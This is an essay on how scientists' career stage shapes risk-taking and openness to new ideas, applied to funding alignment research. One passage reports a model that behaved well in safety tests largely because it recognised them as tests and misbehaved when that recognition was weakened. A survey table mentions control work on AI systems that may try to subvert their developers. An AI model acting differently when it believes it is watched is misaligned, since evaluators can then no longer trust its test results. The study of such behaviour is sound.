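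Older geologists accepted plate tectonics sooner than younger ones. Sobchuk and Beheim (2025), in *Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?*, suggest that the older geologists had more job security, which made it safer to hold an unorthodox view. This fits the insurance argument, although agreeing with an unpopular theory is a much smaller risk than spending five years on a project that will probably fail.

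These theories were also unusually hard to resist. Azoulay and his co-authors point out that paradigm shifts are rare, and that scientists lose a great deal by ignoring one once it has arrived. A high-risk project begins long before then, when there is little evidence that the idea is right.

*Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas* (Packalen and Bhattacharya, 2019) analysed the text of 20 million biomedical articles and found that younger researchers' papers were more likely to build on new ideas. *Old and Connected versus Young and Creative* (Cheng and Weinberg, 2024) also found that young scientists were more open to adopting others' new ideas, but that mid-career scientists had an advantage in spreading their own new ideas because they were more central in scientific networks. In Cheng and Weinberg's simulations, the ageing of people who have new ideas and the ageing of potential adopters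 had similar effects on how far important ideas spread.

The two sets of findings are compatible, because a scientist can accept a theory without building on it. Older scientists seem to recognise a successful theory about as readily as younger ones, but they are less likely to base their next paper on a recent idea. A 60-year-old biologist, for example, may be convinced that a new method works and still use the equipment and skills her laboratory already has.

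### How a field can change when few people change their minds

Sobchuk and Beheim divide a change in a group's average opinion into three parts, which come from people who stay and change their minds, people who leave, and people who arrive. Suppose three of a field's ten scientists accept a new theory. Over the next decade, two opponents retire, two newcomers who accept the theory replace them, and one of the remaining opponents changes his mind. Six of the ten now accept it, a rise of 30 percentage points.

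The newcomers make up a fifth of the field, and their support is 70 points above the old average of 30%, so their arrival adds 14 points. The retired scientists also made up a fifth, and their support was 30 points below the average, so their departure adds 6. One scientist's change of mind adds the other 10.

In a growing field, departures matter even less. If ten newcomers who accepted the theory joined the original ten, support would rise from 30% to 65% even if nobody left or changed their mind. Alignment research has grown from very few full-time researchers in about a decade, so newcomers could change its direction while all its early leaders are still working.

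Sobchuk and Beheim applied this method to 23,162 works of English-language fiction by 6,177 authors, published between 1850 and 1940. They chose novels because novelists mostly work alone, which makes it easier to separate one generation's contribution from another's. Turnover among authors changed the topics of books more than authors' own changes of interest did, and the arrival of new authors had almost twice the effect of the departure of existing ones. In their simulations, this gap came from differences in the length of authors' careers.

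The method can't show whether a leader's presence keeps some newcomers from entering a field. To find out, researchers need to compare similar fields with and without their leaders.

### The deaths of 452 leading scientists

Comparing a field before and after its leader leaves is usually misleading, because scientists often leave fields that are running out of good problems. A leader's early death allows a better comparison, since it rarely has anything to do with how the field is doing. Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin used early deaths in this way.

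"Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" starts with 12,935 elite life scientists, about 5% of the profession. To qualify, a scientist had to be among the most highly funded or cited, hold many patents, belong to the National Academy of Sciences or of Medicine, or have won certain awards earlier in their career. Between 1975 and 2003, 452 of them died while still publishing or winning grants, at a median age of 61. About 41% died suddenly, and about half died after a long illness.

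The economists then had to define each scientist's field without using co-authorship or citations, because a death might change both. They took every paper from the scientist's last five years that listed her as last author, the position biologists give the head of the laboratory. For each paper, they used PubMed, the American government's index of biomedical research, to find articles on similar subjects. PubMed's algorithm compares the words in titles and abstracts, along with keywords that professional indexers assign. The economists treated each resulting group as a subfield.

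Ira Herskowitz, a yeast biologist who died of cancer in 2003, was last author on 12 papers in his final five years, and each paper defines a subfield. The subfield built around his 1998 paper on how yeast forms spores had 72 related articles. The 452 scientists had 3,076 subfields in total, which averaged about 76 articles each by the time of the scientist's death.

For comparison, the economists looked for papers in the same journal and year whose last author was a living elite scientist. They kept those that had a similar number of authors and citations and whose last author was within five years of the dead scientist's age. They built a subfield around each paper in the same way, giving them 31,142 control subfields. Before the deaths, the two groups of subfields had grown at similar rates.

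The study measures how a subfield changes after its star's death relative to control subfields. Suppose that a dead scientist's subfield went from 10 papers a year to 8, while its controls went from 10 to 7. The subfield has shrunk, but it is 14% larger than it would probably have been if she had lived. In the raw averages, activity in both groups peaked about two years before the death and then declined, perhaps because a subfield that a star has recently worked on is likely to be near its height. The dead stars' subfields declined more slowly than the controls, which popular accounts sometimes describe as a burst of new work.

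### Fewer papers from colleagues, more from everyone else

After a star's death, papers by her former co-authors fell by 20.7% compared with the controls, and papers by other scientists rose by 8.6%. Neither figure includes the star's own papers. Former co-authors had written only about 11% of the papers in a typical subfield, so for every 100 papers, they would write about 2 fewer and everyone else about 8 more. Papers by all authors together rose by an estimated 5.2%, but this estimate is too uncertain to rule out no change. The subfields did not collapse, although Sobchuk and Beheim cite this study as evidence that they did.

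The two effects built up gradually, and within five years the extra papers from other scientists had fully made up for the missing ones from co-authors. NIH grants followed the same pattern, with about 23% fewer going to former co-authors and about 12% more to other scientists.

The estimated fall among co-authors is less certain than the estimated rise among others. The National Bureau of Economic Research's summary (2016) of an earlier version of the study gave a fall of about 40%, roughly twice the published figure, and a rise of 8%, close to the published figure. The fall was also smaller when the economists treated all of a star's work as a single field.

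The extra papers were much more likely than most to be highly cited:

| Citation rank among biomedical papers of the same year | Change in papers by scientists who had never worked with the star |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| Top 25%, outside the top 5% | +13% |
| Top 5%, outside the top 1% | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

The changes in the bottom three rows of the ranking, up to the third quarter, are too small to distinguish from zero. Very few papers reach the top 1%, so a 38% rise is a small number of papers, but they are the closest thing in the data to successful high-risk projects.

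The new papers mostly dealt with the subfield's central questions. But the growth came only from papers that cited no earlier work from the subfield, and the new papers tended to use more recent ideas. A star's death seems to have let in people who tried to answer the same questions with knowledge from elsewhere.

Azoulay and colleagues describe a series of small revolutions, in which new ideas become prominent without necessarily replacing earlier approaches. They checked the new papers with a version of the disruption index and found no sign that the papers had radically disrupted the subfield.

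### Outsiders, but not necessarily beginners

The scientists behind the growth had done little or no earlier work in the subfield, but Azoulay and his co-authors describe them as "not necessarily novice scientists". Only about 1% of the articles in these subfields came from scientists publishing for the first time. The growth is therefore not clear evidence for giving early-career researchers a chance.

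The study provides little evidence about beginners. The economists could look up earlier work only for people who had held faculty posts at American medical schools or received NIH grants, so they missed students who later left academic research, as well as scientists in companies and abroad. When they could identify more than one of a paper's authors, they classified the paper by the one who had done the most in the subfield. Many of the papers probably came from laboratories where a student or postdoc ran the experiments, but an established scientist would usually have had to decide to enter the subfield and pay for the work.

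The entrants were more like a tenured physicist considering alignment than a new doctoral student. They already had a laboratory, a salary and a reputation in another subject, and could return to it if the new work went badly.

### Were outsiders blocked or deterred?

Hardly any of these stars were in a position to keep rivals out by rejecting their grant applications or papers. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on the NIH panels that judge applications, and another three edited journals. Leaving out these six hardly changed the results. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders stayed away because they didn't want to challenge a dominant figure, and that the stars didn't need to do anything to stop them.

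The differences between subfields support this. Outsiders' papers rose by 13% after the deaths of the more highly cited stars, and by about 4%, which may just be chance, after the deaths of the others. When the economists compared stars by total grant money instead, the rises were 18% for the better-funded stars and 1% for the others.

Outsiders may have been intimidated, or they may have thought a large, well-funded laboratory would probably solve the problem first and chosen a different problem. These figures fit both explanations, and in both cases a good idea goes untried although nobody has rejected it.

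Some of a star's influence may continue after her death. After the more eminent stars died, outsiders' papers rose by 14% in subfields where few or none of the star's co-authors had recently served on NIH panels. Where more of them had, outsiders' papers fell by an estimated 7% or so, but that estimate rests on only 1,552 subfields and is very uncertain. Outsiders also seemed to enter less often when a subfield's members agreed closely on questions and methods or mostly wrote papers with one another. The economists present these comparisons as correlations, and several of the differences could be due to chance.

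### Which deaths made a difference

In this study, most of the effect came from the stars who died youngest. Fields whose stars died at an advanced age changed little, although that estimate is imprecise. Planck suggested that new ideas take hold only after an older generation dies, but if elderly leaders were the main obstacle, their deaths should have made the most difference. One possible reason they didn't is that elderly stars have often already handed much of their fields over to others. The result is another reason to doubt that ending mandatory retirement did much to hold American science back.

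The increase was also largest where the star's work had been losing momentum in the years before she died. A star who has already done her best work in a subfield may still be eminent enough to keep others out, which leaves important questions to a laboratory that is making less progress on them.

### What other fields lose

A gain for one subfield isn't necessarily a gain for science as a whole. Azoulay and colleagues found that the scientists who moved into the star's subfield didn't publish more papers or receive more grants overall. Their papers there replaced work they would otherwise have done elsewhere.

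If a scientist who writes five papers a year starts writing one of them in a star's subfield after the star dies, that subfield gains a paper and her old subfield loses one. Science gains only if the new paper is worth more than the one she gave up. The papers newcomers actually wrote were highly cited, so they may well have been worth more, but nobody knows how good the unwritten ones would have been.

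The comparison also begins late in the stars' careers, so it can't measure their earlier contributions. In Inverse's *The Death of a Famous Scientist Breathes New Life Into Their Field*, Graff Zivin said, "We are NOT saying that stars are bad for science." Some of the newcomers will become stars and discourage the next group of outsiders.

Azoulay and his co-authors suggest that control over a new field may even be useful. It can help people build on shared assumptions and methods, and the prospect of leading a field might encourage scientists to take the risk of starting one. For these reasons, they decline to draw policy conclusions from their results.

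### Room for challengers in alignment research

If established researchers deter others without meaning to, a funder can't find the problem by checking whether its reviewers are fair. Suppose one research programme dominates the search for ways to detect hidden misbehaviour in AI models. A statistician with a different idea may decide that she can't compete with the programme's leader and never apply, so a check for unfair rejections would miss her.

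The funder could respond by inviting proposals for other approaches to the same problem and by contacting people in neighbouring fields directly. It could also choose reviewers who have never worked with the programme's leader, though a small field has few qualified people to choose from. These steps leave the leader in place and preserve the output of her collaborators, which fell sharply after the deaths in the study. They also don't require the challengers to be young. On this evidence, a good challenger is someone who can understand the central question and bring knowledge the field lacks.

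The argument for protecting a new field applies more to alignment than to most sciences, because alignment researchers still lack agreed methods. But funders in a new field also have less evidence about which research programme deserves protection, so a funder that backs only the leading programme could be protecting the wrong one.

How well the results carry over probably depends on the kind of alignment research. Azoulay and colleagues studied university life sciences and say it is an open question whether their results hold for industrial research. They expect insiders to take over from a leader when research depends on expensive, specialised equipment. Experiments on unreleased models at AI companies may work this way, since they use large amounts of computing power and outsiders can't run them without the company's permission. Azoulay and colleagues think newcomers may find it easier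 to enter fields where scientists work alone or in very small groups. Mathematical alignment research is closer to this, since a newcomer needs little more than time and a salary.

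## Why do experienced researchers stay with their own research programmes?

The leading scientists whose early deaths opened up their subfields had unintentionally kept outsiders away. So when a senior researcher stays with a programme that has stopped producing much, other ideas, both hers and other people's, may go untried. An experienced researcher can have at least four reasons for staying, one of which is good, though critics tend to call this persistence stubbornness.

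### Habit, past spending, reputation and skill

Years in one field leave a researcher with settled ideas about what the problems are and which methods solve them. Dane, in *Reconsidering the trade-off between expertise and flexibility* (2010), uses the term cognitive entrenchment for knowledge of this kind that has become highly stable. Psychologists can produce a small version of it in a few minutes by asking people to measure out water with jugs. They set several problems in a row that need the same long method, which is to fill the largest jug, then pour from it to fill the middle-sized jug once and the smallest twice. Then they ask for 20 units from jugs that hold 23, 49 and 3. Most people use the long method again (49 − 23 − 3 − 3), although 23 − 3 gives the answer.

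Dane argues that experts can avoid entrenchment, which he says depends on their surroundings and where they direct their attention, as well as on how much they know. An expert whose problems keep changing, or who stays interested in other subjects, may remain flexible. Dane's argument is theoretical, but it fits the scientists who kept entering new fields and were still producing disruptive work late in their careers.

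A researcher without such habits might still stay because of the time and money she has already spent. Sunk-cost reasoning treats these as a reason to continue, even though she cannot recover them.

A leader may also stay to protect her reputation or her staff. Her name is on the programme, and in Prendergast and Stole's model, a veteran might defend an old decision to avoid looking as if she had judged badly. She may also have hired people for skills that only this programme needs. They could lose their jobs if she drops it, so she may put off the decision even if she doesn't care about her reputation.

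The good reason to stay is skill. After ten years on one approach, a researcher can work with it much faster than anyone else could, and she would lose that advantage by switching to another.

### When should past work count?

An experienced researcher and a newcomer can agree about the prospects of two research programmes and still be right to choose different ones. Suppose a researcher has spent ten years on programme A. She has the software and knows which methods fail, so each new attempt at a result takes her a year and has a 30% chance of success. In programme B, each attempt has a 40% chance, but her first would take three years because she would have to learn the subject. If a success in either is worth 10 units, staying gives her 3 units a year on average, while her first attempt in B would give her 4 units over three years, or about 1.3 a year. A newcomer who would need three years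 to make a first attempt in either programme should start with B, where the chance of success is higher.

Her advantage is temporary, because after the first attempt she could work as fast in B as she does in A. Like the physicist moving into alignment, she gains from the time spent learning only if she has enough years left, in her case more than eight.

Suppose a team has spent £4 million on a tool for finding hidden goals in AI models. Finishing it would cost another £1 million, and it would have a 10% chance of working. For the same £1 million, the team could build a different, equally useful tool from scratch, with a 30% chance of working. The team should switch, even though its leader says that stopping would waste £4 million. That money is gone whichever tool the team builds, and the 10% estimate already includes the progress it paid for.

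If the researchers had received their skills, tools and results as a gift, the researcher in the first example would still stay with programme A, but the team in the second would have no reason to put its next million into the half-built tool. Past spending can even be a reason to stop, because a team that has spent £4 million without getting a working tool has evidence that the problem is hard.

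An outsider can't easily run this check, because all four reasons produce the same behaviour. A funder who sees a professor turn down a promising new topic doesn't know whether the professor is protecting her reputation or correctly judging that she would be slow at it.

### How specialists respond to the unexpected

If experience makes researchers rigid, experienced researchers should make less use of information they weren't looking for. *Serendipity in Science* (Nahm, Murciano-Goroff and colleagues, 2023) tests this using a change in how libraries shelved their journals.

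In the 1980s, scientists still found most of their reading on library shelves. North American research libraries generally shelved journals alphabetically by title, but those with an organisation's name in the title went under the organisation. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* therefore stood under "A". New cataloguing rules, which most libraries adopted in 1981, moved it to "J", so a doctor who went to fetch it would now pass different journals. These moves had nothing to do with the journals' subjects or quality, so they worked much like a random shuffle.

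Nahm and colleagues studied about 2.4 million papers by 523,511 scientists at 115 universities. After the change, a scientist's chance of citing a journal new to them rose by 1 to 5 percentage points, from about 69%. The researchers then compared scientists by "depth of experience", the share of a person's earlier papers in their main field. This measures specialisation, so a 30-year-old who has published in only one field scores higher than a 60-year-old who has worked in several.

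The most specialised scientists responded differently from the least specialised, but not by much. Relative to the least specialised, reshelving made them:

- 2.31% less likely to cite an unfamiliar journal
- 2.64% more likely to cite a familiar one
- 2.52% more likely to write a paper with a negative disruption score

The first of these is a gap of 1.6 percentage points, or about 16 papers in every thousand. It compares the two extremes of the scale, so the gap between two ordinary scientists would be smaller. There was no significant difference in the chance of writing a disruptive paper, although Nahm and colleagues write in their discussion that experienced scientists "produced less innovative work". A scientist's range of reading mattered more. Scientists who had cited the most work from outside their main field were 8% more likely to write a disruptive paper than those who had cited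 the least.

Career age made very little difference. Each extra year lowered a scientist's chance of citing an unfamiliar journal after the change by 0.02 percentage points, and the chance of publishing a disruptive paper by 0.03 points. Over a 30-year career, the declines total 0.6 and 0.9 points.

The cause is also somewhat uncertain. Nahm and colleagues found the exact date of the change for only 49 of the 115 libraries and assumed 1981 for the others, so nearly nine in ten universities in the data switch in the same year. Anything else that affected specialists and generalists differently in the 1980s could therefore look like an effect of the shelves. The results held when the researchers used only universities with known dates, but most of those switched in 1981 too.

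Even if the effect is real, rigid thinking may not be the cause. A specialist may gain less from a random neighbouring journal than someone who works across several fields, and might be right to skip it. An unfamiliar journal is also a much milder surprise than a result suggesting that one's research programme won't work. The study is evidence that specialists slightly prefer familiar material, a tendency like the gradual ageing of scientists' references, but not that experienced people can't change their minds.

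### Three alignment programmes that changed course

Several leaders in alignment have publicly revised or dropped a programme. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, did so most bluntly. In 2017 it began a set of projects to build AI on new foundations that people could understand from the start, instead of training networks and then trying to interpret them. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) explained the reasoning behind the projects and announced that the institute would share less of its research by default.

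In December 2019, MIRI's leaders said they were making "steady progress" but were disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, in *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He thought it was moving too slowly, given how soon he expected very capable AI. He couldn't tell whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the problem or a flaw in the theory, and some staff still hoped to rescue the project.

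MIRI's leaders took about three and a half years to give up the programme and longer to replace it. According to the institute, they spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans, and in 2023 made policy and public communication their priority. In a note to the announcement of that change, one dissenter argued that research was still what the institute did best, which is the skill argument for staying.

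Soares and Yudkowsky changed their plans more than their view of the problem. They remained pessimistic about most other approaches, and Soares expected their next research to look unlike the work popular elsewhere. They may have been entrenched, or they may have correctly judged that the alternatives were no better. Yudkowsky had changed his mind on a larger question before. He founded the institute to speed up the arrival of AI smarter than humans, because he assumed that greater intelligence would bring better morals, but by about 2003 he had decided that this assumption was wrong.

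MIRI's changes of direction affected its staff unevenly. Some left in 2020 because the institute was moving away from the work that suited them. In June 2024, its leaders decided to part with the Agent Foundations team, which worked on an older, mathematical programme, and the team's researchers lost their salaries. MIRI (2024) said that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, no longer expected significant results from it in time. One of the researchers, Abram Demski, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been out of a job for over a month and had lost much of his research time that year to the decision and then to job applications. He had set up a page where readers could pay for his work. At the end of the year, MIRI had just over two years of reserves, more than it had usually had when raising money in the past.

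Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Neel Nanda leads, made a less painful change. Its long-term goal was to reverse-engineer neural networks almost completely. In April 2024, the team's two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to study how they work. For months, the researchers improved the autoencoders' scores on technical measures without knowing whether this made them more useful. "I honestly don't think I learned that much in the first half of 2024," Nanda told an audience in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025).

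They then tested the tool on a practical task, detecting harmful requests to a chatbot, including requests disguised with tricks that hadn't appeared in training. Team members Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared it with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal activity directly. The probe was nearly perfect, even on requests that used the new tricks. Classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features did clearly worse on those requests, and extra training on chat data closed only about half of the gap. By spring 2025 the team had made this research a lower priority, partly because other groups had reported similar failures.

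In late 2025, the team announced a wider change in *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*. It would stop pursuing near-complete reverse-engineering and choose problems that matter for safety, using whatever method works. The main reasons were that complete understanding still seemed far away and that newer models had made it possible to study safety problems directly. The team's leading example came from the AI company Anthropic, whose model Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to behave perfectly in safety tests, largely because it recognised that they were tests. When Anthropic's researchers weakened that recognition with a simple adjustment to the model's internal activity, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method.

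The change took about a year and a half, counting from the April 2024 goals. The main drawback was slow progress in 2024, and some people criticised the field for not seeing the problem sooner. The researchers kept their employer and argue that their skills transfer to the new work, so they lost little by moving. That may be one reason they moved faster than MIRI.

The third case is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. Its director, David Dalrymple, set out in early 2024 to show that advanced AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees of safety. He planned to spend £18 million of the programme's money on training specialised AI systems. In November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* said that general AI systems had improved so fast that it was better to spend the effort on the mathematical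 tools. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* confirms that the £18 million went elsewhere. Any group that had planned its work around that money had to look for another source.

Dalrymple changed the method but said he believed in the goal as strongly as before. His change was the easiest to make because he could attribute it to other people's unexpected progress without calling his original idea wrong.

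These cases show that experienced alignment researchers can, within a few years, abandon work they have championed, but not how often this happens. One reader thanked Nanda for his post because "most people pivot quietly", and a leader who should have changed course but didn't has no change to announce.

### Neural networks before 2012

Another commenter on the Google DeepMind post objected, more basically, that researchers could seldom have predicted how the most important breakthroughs would be useful. On this view, leaders who seem entrenched may just be persistent, and those who drop a programme after a few poor years will miss the discoveries that need patience.

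Neural networks are the obvious example. Geoffrey Hinton began working on them in the 1970s. Through much of the 1990s and 2000s, most machine-learning researchers preferred other techniques, such as kernel methods, while Hinton, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and a few others kept working on neural networks. In 2012, when Hinton was 64, he and two of his students entered AlexNet in a contest to recognise objects in photographs. It got about 15% of the images wrong, compared with about 26% for the next best entry, and within a few years most of the field had switched to neural networks. A funder who had treated Hinton's age and long attachment to one idea as signs of entrenchment would have cut off work that modern AI depends on.

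However, people remember Hinton because he was right, and hardly anyone remembers researchers who held on to an unpopular idea for thirty years and failed. His example shows that long persistence can succeed, but a funder can't estimate the odds from it.

In 2005, someone could have seen that neural networks already worked on small problems, since banks had used LeCun's to read handwritten cheques in the 1990s. It was also plausible that they failed on larger problems because they needed far more examples and computing power than anyone had. If so, results would improve as data and computers did. But this is much easier to see now than it was then, and anyone can excuse a failing programme by saying that computers are too slow.

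Whether such an excuse is reasonable makes a large difference to what a failure means. Suppose a programme has a 20% chance of being sound, and that a sound programme has a 25% chance each year of reaching a certain milestone, which an unsound one never reaches. After five years without the milestone, the probability that the programme is sound has fallen to

(0.2 × 0.75⁵) / (0.2 × 0.75⁵ + 0.8) ≈ 0.056

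or under 6%. But if nobody could reach the milestone without computers that won't exist for another ten years, five barren years reveal nothing, and the probability is still 20%. In 2020 Soares was in a worse position than either, because he couldn't say which part of the work had failed.

### Writing down when to stop

A researcher could make the excuse testable by writing it down at the start. She would state what the programme should achieve by a certain date if it is sound, what it needs from outside, such as faster computers, and what should happen once it has them. Five years later, anyone could check the claim that "we always said this needed more computing power." It also helps to write this early because she has put little into the programme by then, has no staff to protect, and can still be honest about the odds without hurting her reputation.

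The Google DeepMind team uses a strict version of this for exploratory work. *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* recommends setting a time limit, with a target of two weeks for early signs that a direction is working. Researchers then look for an objective task on which their insight helps, and ideally discuss it with someone outside the project. If they find no such task but want to continue, they should extend only once, with a new time limit. The team thinks many researchers persist too long on unproductive work, and fewer give up too soon.

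A two-week limit on whole projects would end nearly every high-risk one. The team's version is less severe, since researchers may switch to another approach to the same problem, and the team accepts that some work needs longer. Its members disagree about how much open-ended science to do, and concede that the biggest insights might come from the undirected work that short limits discourage. Their advice comes from their own experience, and they haven't compared it with the alternatives in a controlled way.

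For a high-risk project, the condition should concern an intermediate result instead of final success. The Alignment Research Center's mathematical theory has no chance of explaining a commercial model within two years, so failing to do that would not be informative. A better condition might be for the theory to predict, within two years, how often a very small network gives a rare answer, and to do so more accurately than running the network would with the same amount of compute. Missing that target would be informative, and meeting it would be good evidence for the theory even if the final goal were decades away.

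No stopping condition avoids all mistakes. In the example above, a funder who stops after two years without the milestone will abandon 56% of the sound programmes, one who waits five years will abandon 24%, and one who waits ten will abandon 6%. Waiting longer also means spending more on programmes that will never work. The best limit depends on how valuable a success would be and how much time the field has.

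A leader can also choose conditions that are easy to meet, or reinterpret them when the date arrives, so someone without a stake in the programme should judge the result. The staff will still have a stake in it, and Demski's case suggests that a funder should set aside several months' pay for them when the project begins. A leader who concludes that the work has failed could then say so without her colleagues immediately losing their pay.

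## At what career stage were the main alignment research programmes started?

Soares, Nanda and Dalrymple were already leading teams or programmes when they changed course. To learn who takes on a high-risk project in the first place, we need to know how far into their careers people were when their programmes began. Alignment is a small enough field that its main programmes can be listed, but a list of founders is weaker evidence about age than it looks.

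### Thirteen programmes

The latest broad survey of the field is Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the third in a yearly series. It covers work from the year to 30 November 2025 and sorts about 800 links into roughly 70 agendas. For most agendas it lists the funders and some of the people involved, and for many it gives a rough number of full-time staff.

The table below includes programmes that have their own entry in the survey and are closely identified with one or two people. Deciding which programmes meet the second condition is a matter of judgement. Requiring a survey entry excludes some prominent people. Evan Hubinger, for example, leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment methods, but the survey lists his team under the company and not as an agenda.

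The survey has no information on career stage or job security, so a blank cell means only that the survey does not document the programme's start, not that the founder was young or unknown.

| Programme and its aim | People closely identified with it | Start, and their position then | Full-time staff in 2025, and any change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations: define mathematically what it is to be an agent with goals | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Co-founded MIRI in 2000 | No estimate; MIRI parted with its team in 2024 |
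| Assistance games: build AI that is unsure what people want and learns it from them | Stuart Russell | | No estimate |
| Debate: have AI systems argue, so that a person can judge answers too hard to check directly | Geoffrey Irving | | No estimate |
| Reverse engineering: work out the computations inside a trained network | Chris Olah | | 100–200; Google DeepMind's team gave up the full version in 2025 |
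| Heuristic explanations: the Alignment Research Center's mathematical theory of network behaviour | Paul Christiano | Had led OpenAI's alignment team | 1–10 |
| Natural abstractions: find out whether different minds arrive at the same concepts | John Wentworth | | 1–10 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda: one mathematical theory of agents that covers both people and AI | Vanessa Kosoy | | 3 |
| Brain-like AI safety: find the brain circuits behind social instincts and adapt them for AI | Steven Byrnes | Under way by 2023 | 1–5 |
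| Developmental interpretability: track how structure forms in a network as it trains | Daniel Murfet | 2021–2023; university mathematician | 10–50 |
| Guaranteed-safe AI: prove that an AI system's outputs meet a formal specification | David Dalrymple | Public programme in 2024; programme director at ARIA | 10–100; Dalrymple changed his method in 2025 |
| Control: get useful work from AI systems that may be trying to subvert their developers | Buck Shlegeris, Ryan Greenblatt | | 5–50 |
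| Emergent misalignment: explain why training a model on one narrow bad habit can make it behave badly in general | Jan Betley, Owain Evans | 2025 | 10–50 |
| Scientist AI: build AI that predicts and explains but has no goals of its own | Yoshua Bengio | 2025; professor and Turing Award winner | 1–10 |

Arb Research's survey lists people who were working on each agenda in 2025, and they aren't always the people who started it. Its entry for debate leaves out Irving, although he co-wrote one of the papers it cites. Its entry for heuristic explanations lists five researchers but not Christiano. Several programmes also have more than one plausible founder. The entry for guaranteed-safe AI lists Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark as well as Dalrymple. The survey's website, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, dates Dalrymple's list of core safety problems to August 2023.

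A founder's rank in 2025 is a poor guide to their rank when the programme started, because a programme that attracts a hundred researchers tends to make its founder senior. Olah, for example, now heads interpretability research at Anthropic, and many people in the field would call him senior. Filling the blank cells with today's job titles would wrongly suggest that founders were already established when they started their programmes.

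The table also leaves out most of the work. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work on what it calls iterative alignment, which means training a model, looking at what it does, and training it again on better feedback. Nearly every AI company does this, and the survey describes the agenda as leaderless. The ten programmes in the table with staff estimates have at most 488 people combined, and that total probably counts some people twice. The question of who started a programme makes sense only for the part of the field with recognisable founders. That part probably includes most of the high-risk projects, since four of the most theoretical programmes in the table employ ten people or fewer.

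For a few of the thirteen programmes, first-hand accounts describe the founder's circumstances in enough detail to show what they had to lose. One of these programmes counts as two cases, because a mathematician had the idea and three much less experienced people built an organisation around it.

### A mathematician who brought his subject with him

Daniel Murfet had been publishing for at least eight years when his alignment programme gained an organisation in 2023. His University of Melbourne staff profile, *Dr Daniel Murfet*, lists papers in pure mathematics journals from 2015 to 2018, none of them about AI. It gives his interests as mathematical logic, algebraic geometry (the study of the shapes that equations define) and an area of mathematical physics.

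He came to alignment through singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that uses algebraic geometry to study models such as neural networks. A network with only two weights, a and b, which multiplies its input by a × b, shows why geometry matters. Many different pairs of weights produce the same behaviour. For example, 1 and 0.5 halve the input, and so do 0.5 and 1. If both weights range from −1 to 1, every possible network is a point in a square. Networks whose product is within 0.01 of 0.5 fill about 0.7% of the square, while those whose product is within 0.01 of zero fill about 5.6%, eight times as much.

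The difference comes from the shape of the two sets. Weights whose product is 0.5 form a pair of smooth curves, while weights whose product is zero form two straight lines that cross, because only one of the weights needs to be zero. Mathematicians call such a crossing a singularity, and there is a lot of room around it. In the idealised form of learning that the theory describes, a network tends to end up in the roomier region until the training data favour another region strongly enough. This can happen as examples accumulate, and the network may then move to the other region and behave differently. Researchers call this a phase transition.

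Murfet and his colleagues hope to apply this to alignment by detecting such changes while a large network is training. If a dangerous ability or a tendency to deceive forms at a particular moment, a tool that detects it could warn developers before training finishes. The project is high-risk because large networks have billions of weights instead of two, companies don't train them in the idealised way, and a harmful tendency might form too gradually for the tool to detect. Arb Research links to two critiques of the programme, by Vaintrob and Skalse.

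Murfet began this work from a university post. Gradient Institute's *Liam Carroll* describes a 2021 master's thesis on phase transitions in neural networks that Carroll wrote under Murfet, two years before the programme had its own organisation. The 2023 announcement of Timaeus, the nonprofit that took up the programme, credits Murfet with establishing it. A version that Timaeus posted on another forum calls him research director but still describes him as a Melbourne mathematician. In *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*, his profile for MATS, a training programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, he writes, "As of early 2025 I left academia to direct research at Timaeus".

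The order of these steps matters more than his age. The university was employing him to do mathematics when it was least clear that the idea would lead anywhere, and if it had failed, he would have lost some time and a few papers. He left when the programme already had staff and donors. That fits the insurance argument, but it is one case, and he may simply have needed two years to decide. Leaving also increased his personal risk, because a nonprofit that depends on grants is more likely to close than a university mathematics department.

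He also made a shorter move than a change of field suggests, because he chose a machine learning problem to which his own subject applied instead of starting again as a beginner. That kind of move should carry the smaller penalty.

### Three newcomers who built the organisation

The people who founded Timaeus were much less established. They began planning it in June 2023, according to Timaeus, and its first announcement lists a core team of three:

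- Jesse Hoogland, the executive director, had a master's degree in theoretical physics. He had co-founded a health-technology company, trained in alignment at MATS under Hubinger, and worked as a research assistant in David Krueger's laboratory.
- Stan van Wingerden, who ran operations and finances, also had a master's in theoretical physics and had been chief technology officer of an algorithmic trading firm.
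- Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who handled strategy and outreach, was a doctoral student at University College London with a background in mathematics.

None of the three had a secure research post, and a funder who judged them by publications would have had little evidence to use. They were early-career researchers, but two of them had previous work experience. If Timaeus had failed, van Wingerden could probably have returned to finance at a higher salary than a charity pays, which gave him a kind of job security that career age doesn't measure. Gietelink Oldenziel took the most conventional risk, since time spent on an organisation is time away from a thesis.

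Arb Research lists Manifund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and EA Funds as funders of the wider programme. All three make grants to alignment projects, often ones without university backing. Carroll worked for a time as an independent researcher with funding from Lightspeed Grants. By the spring of 2025, Timaeus was advertising research jobs at $70,000 to $140,000 a year. Carroll has since moved to the Gradient Institute, an Australian AI safety organisation, in a post that Timaeus helps to fund. A student who wrote a thesis on an obscure theory in 2021 could make a career of it within about four years, though few donors could have promised him that at the start.

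The three founders raised money, hired people, ran conferences, and recruited mathematicians and physicists to the subject. The central idea came from Murfet, who had been supervising work on it for at least two years. The programme could accurately be credited either to an established scientist from another discipline, who had the idea, or to people with hardly any research record, who took the risk of creating an organisation.

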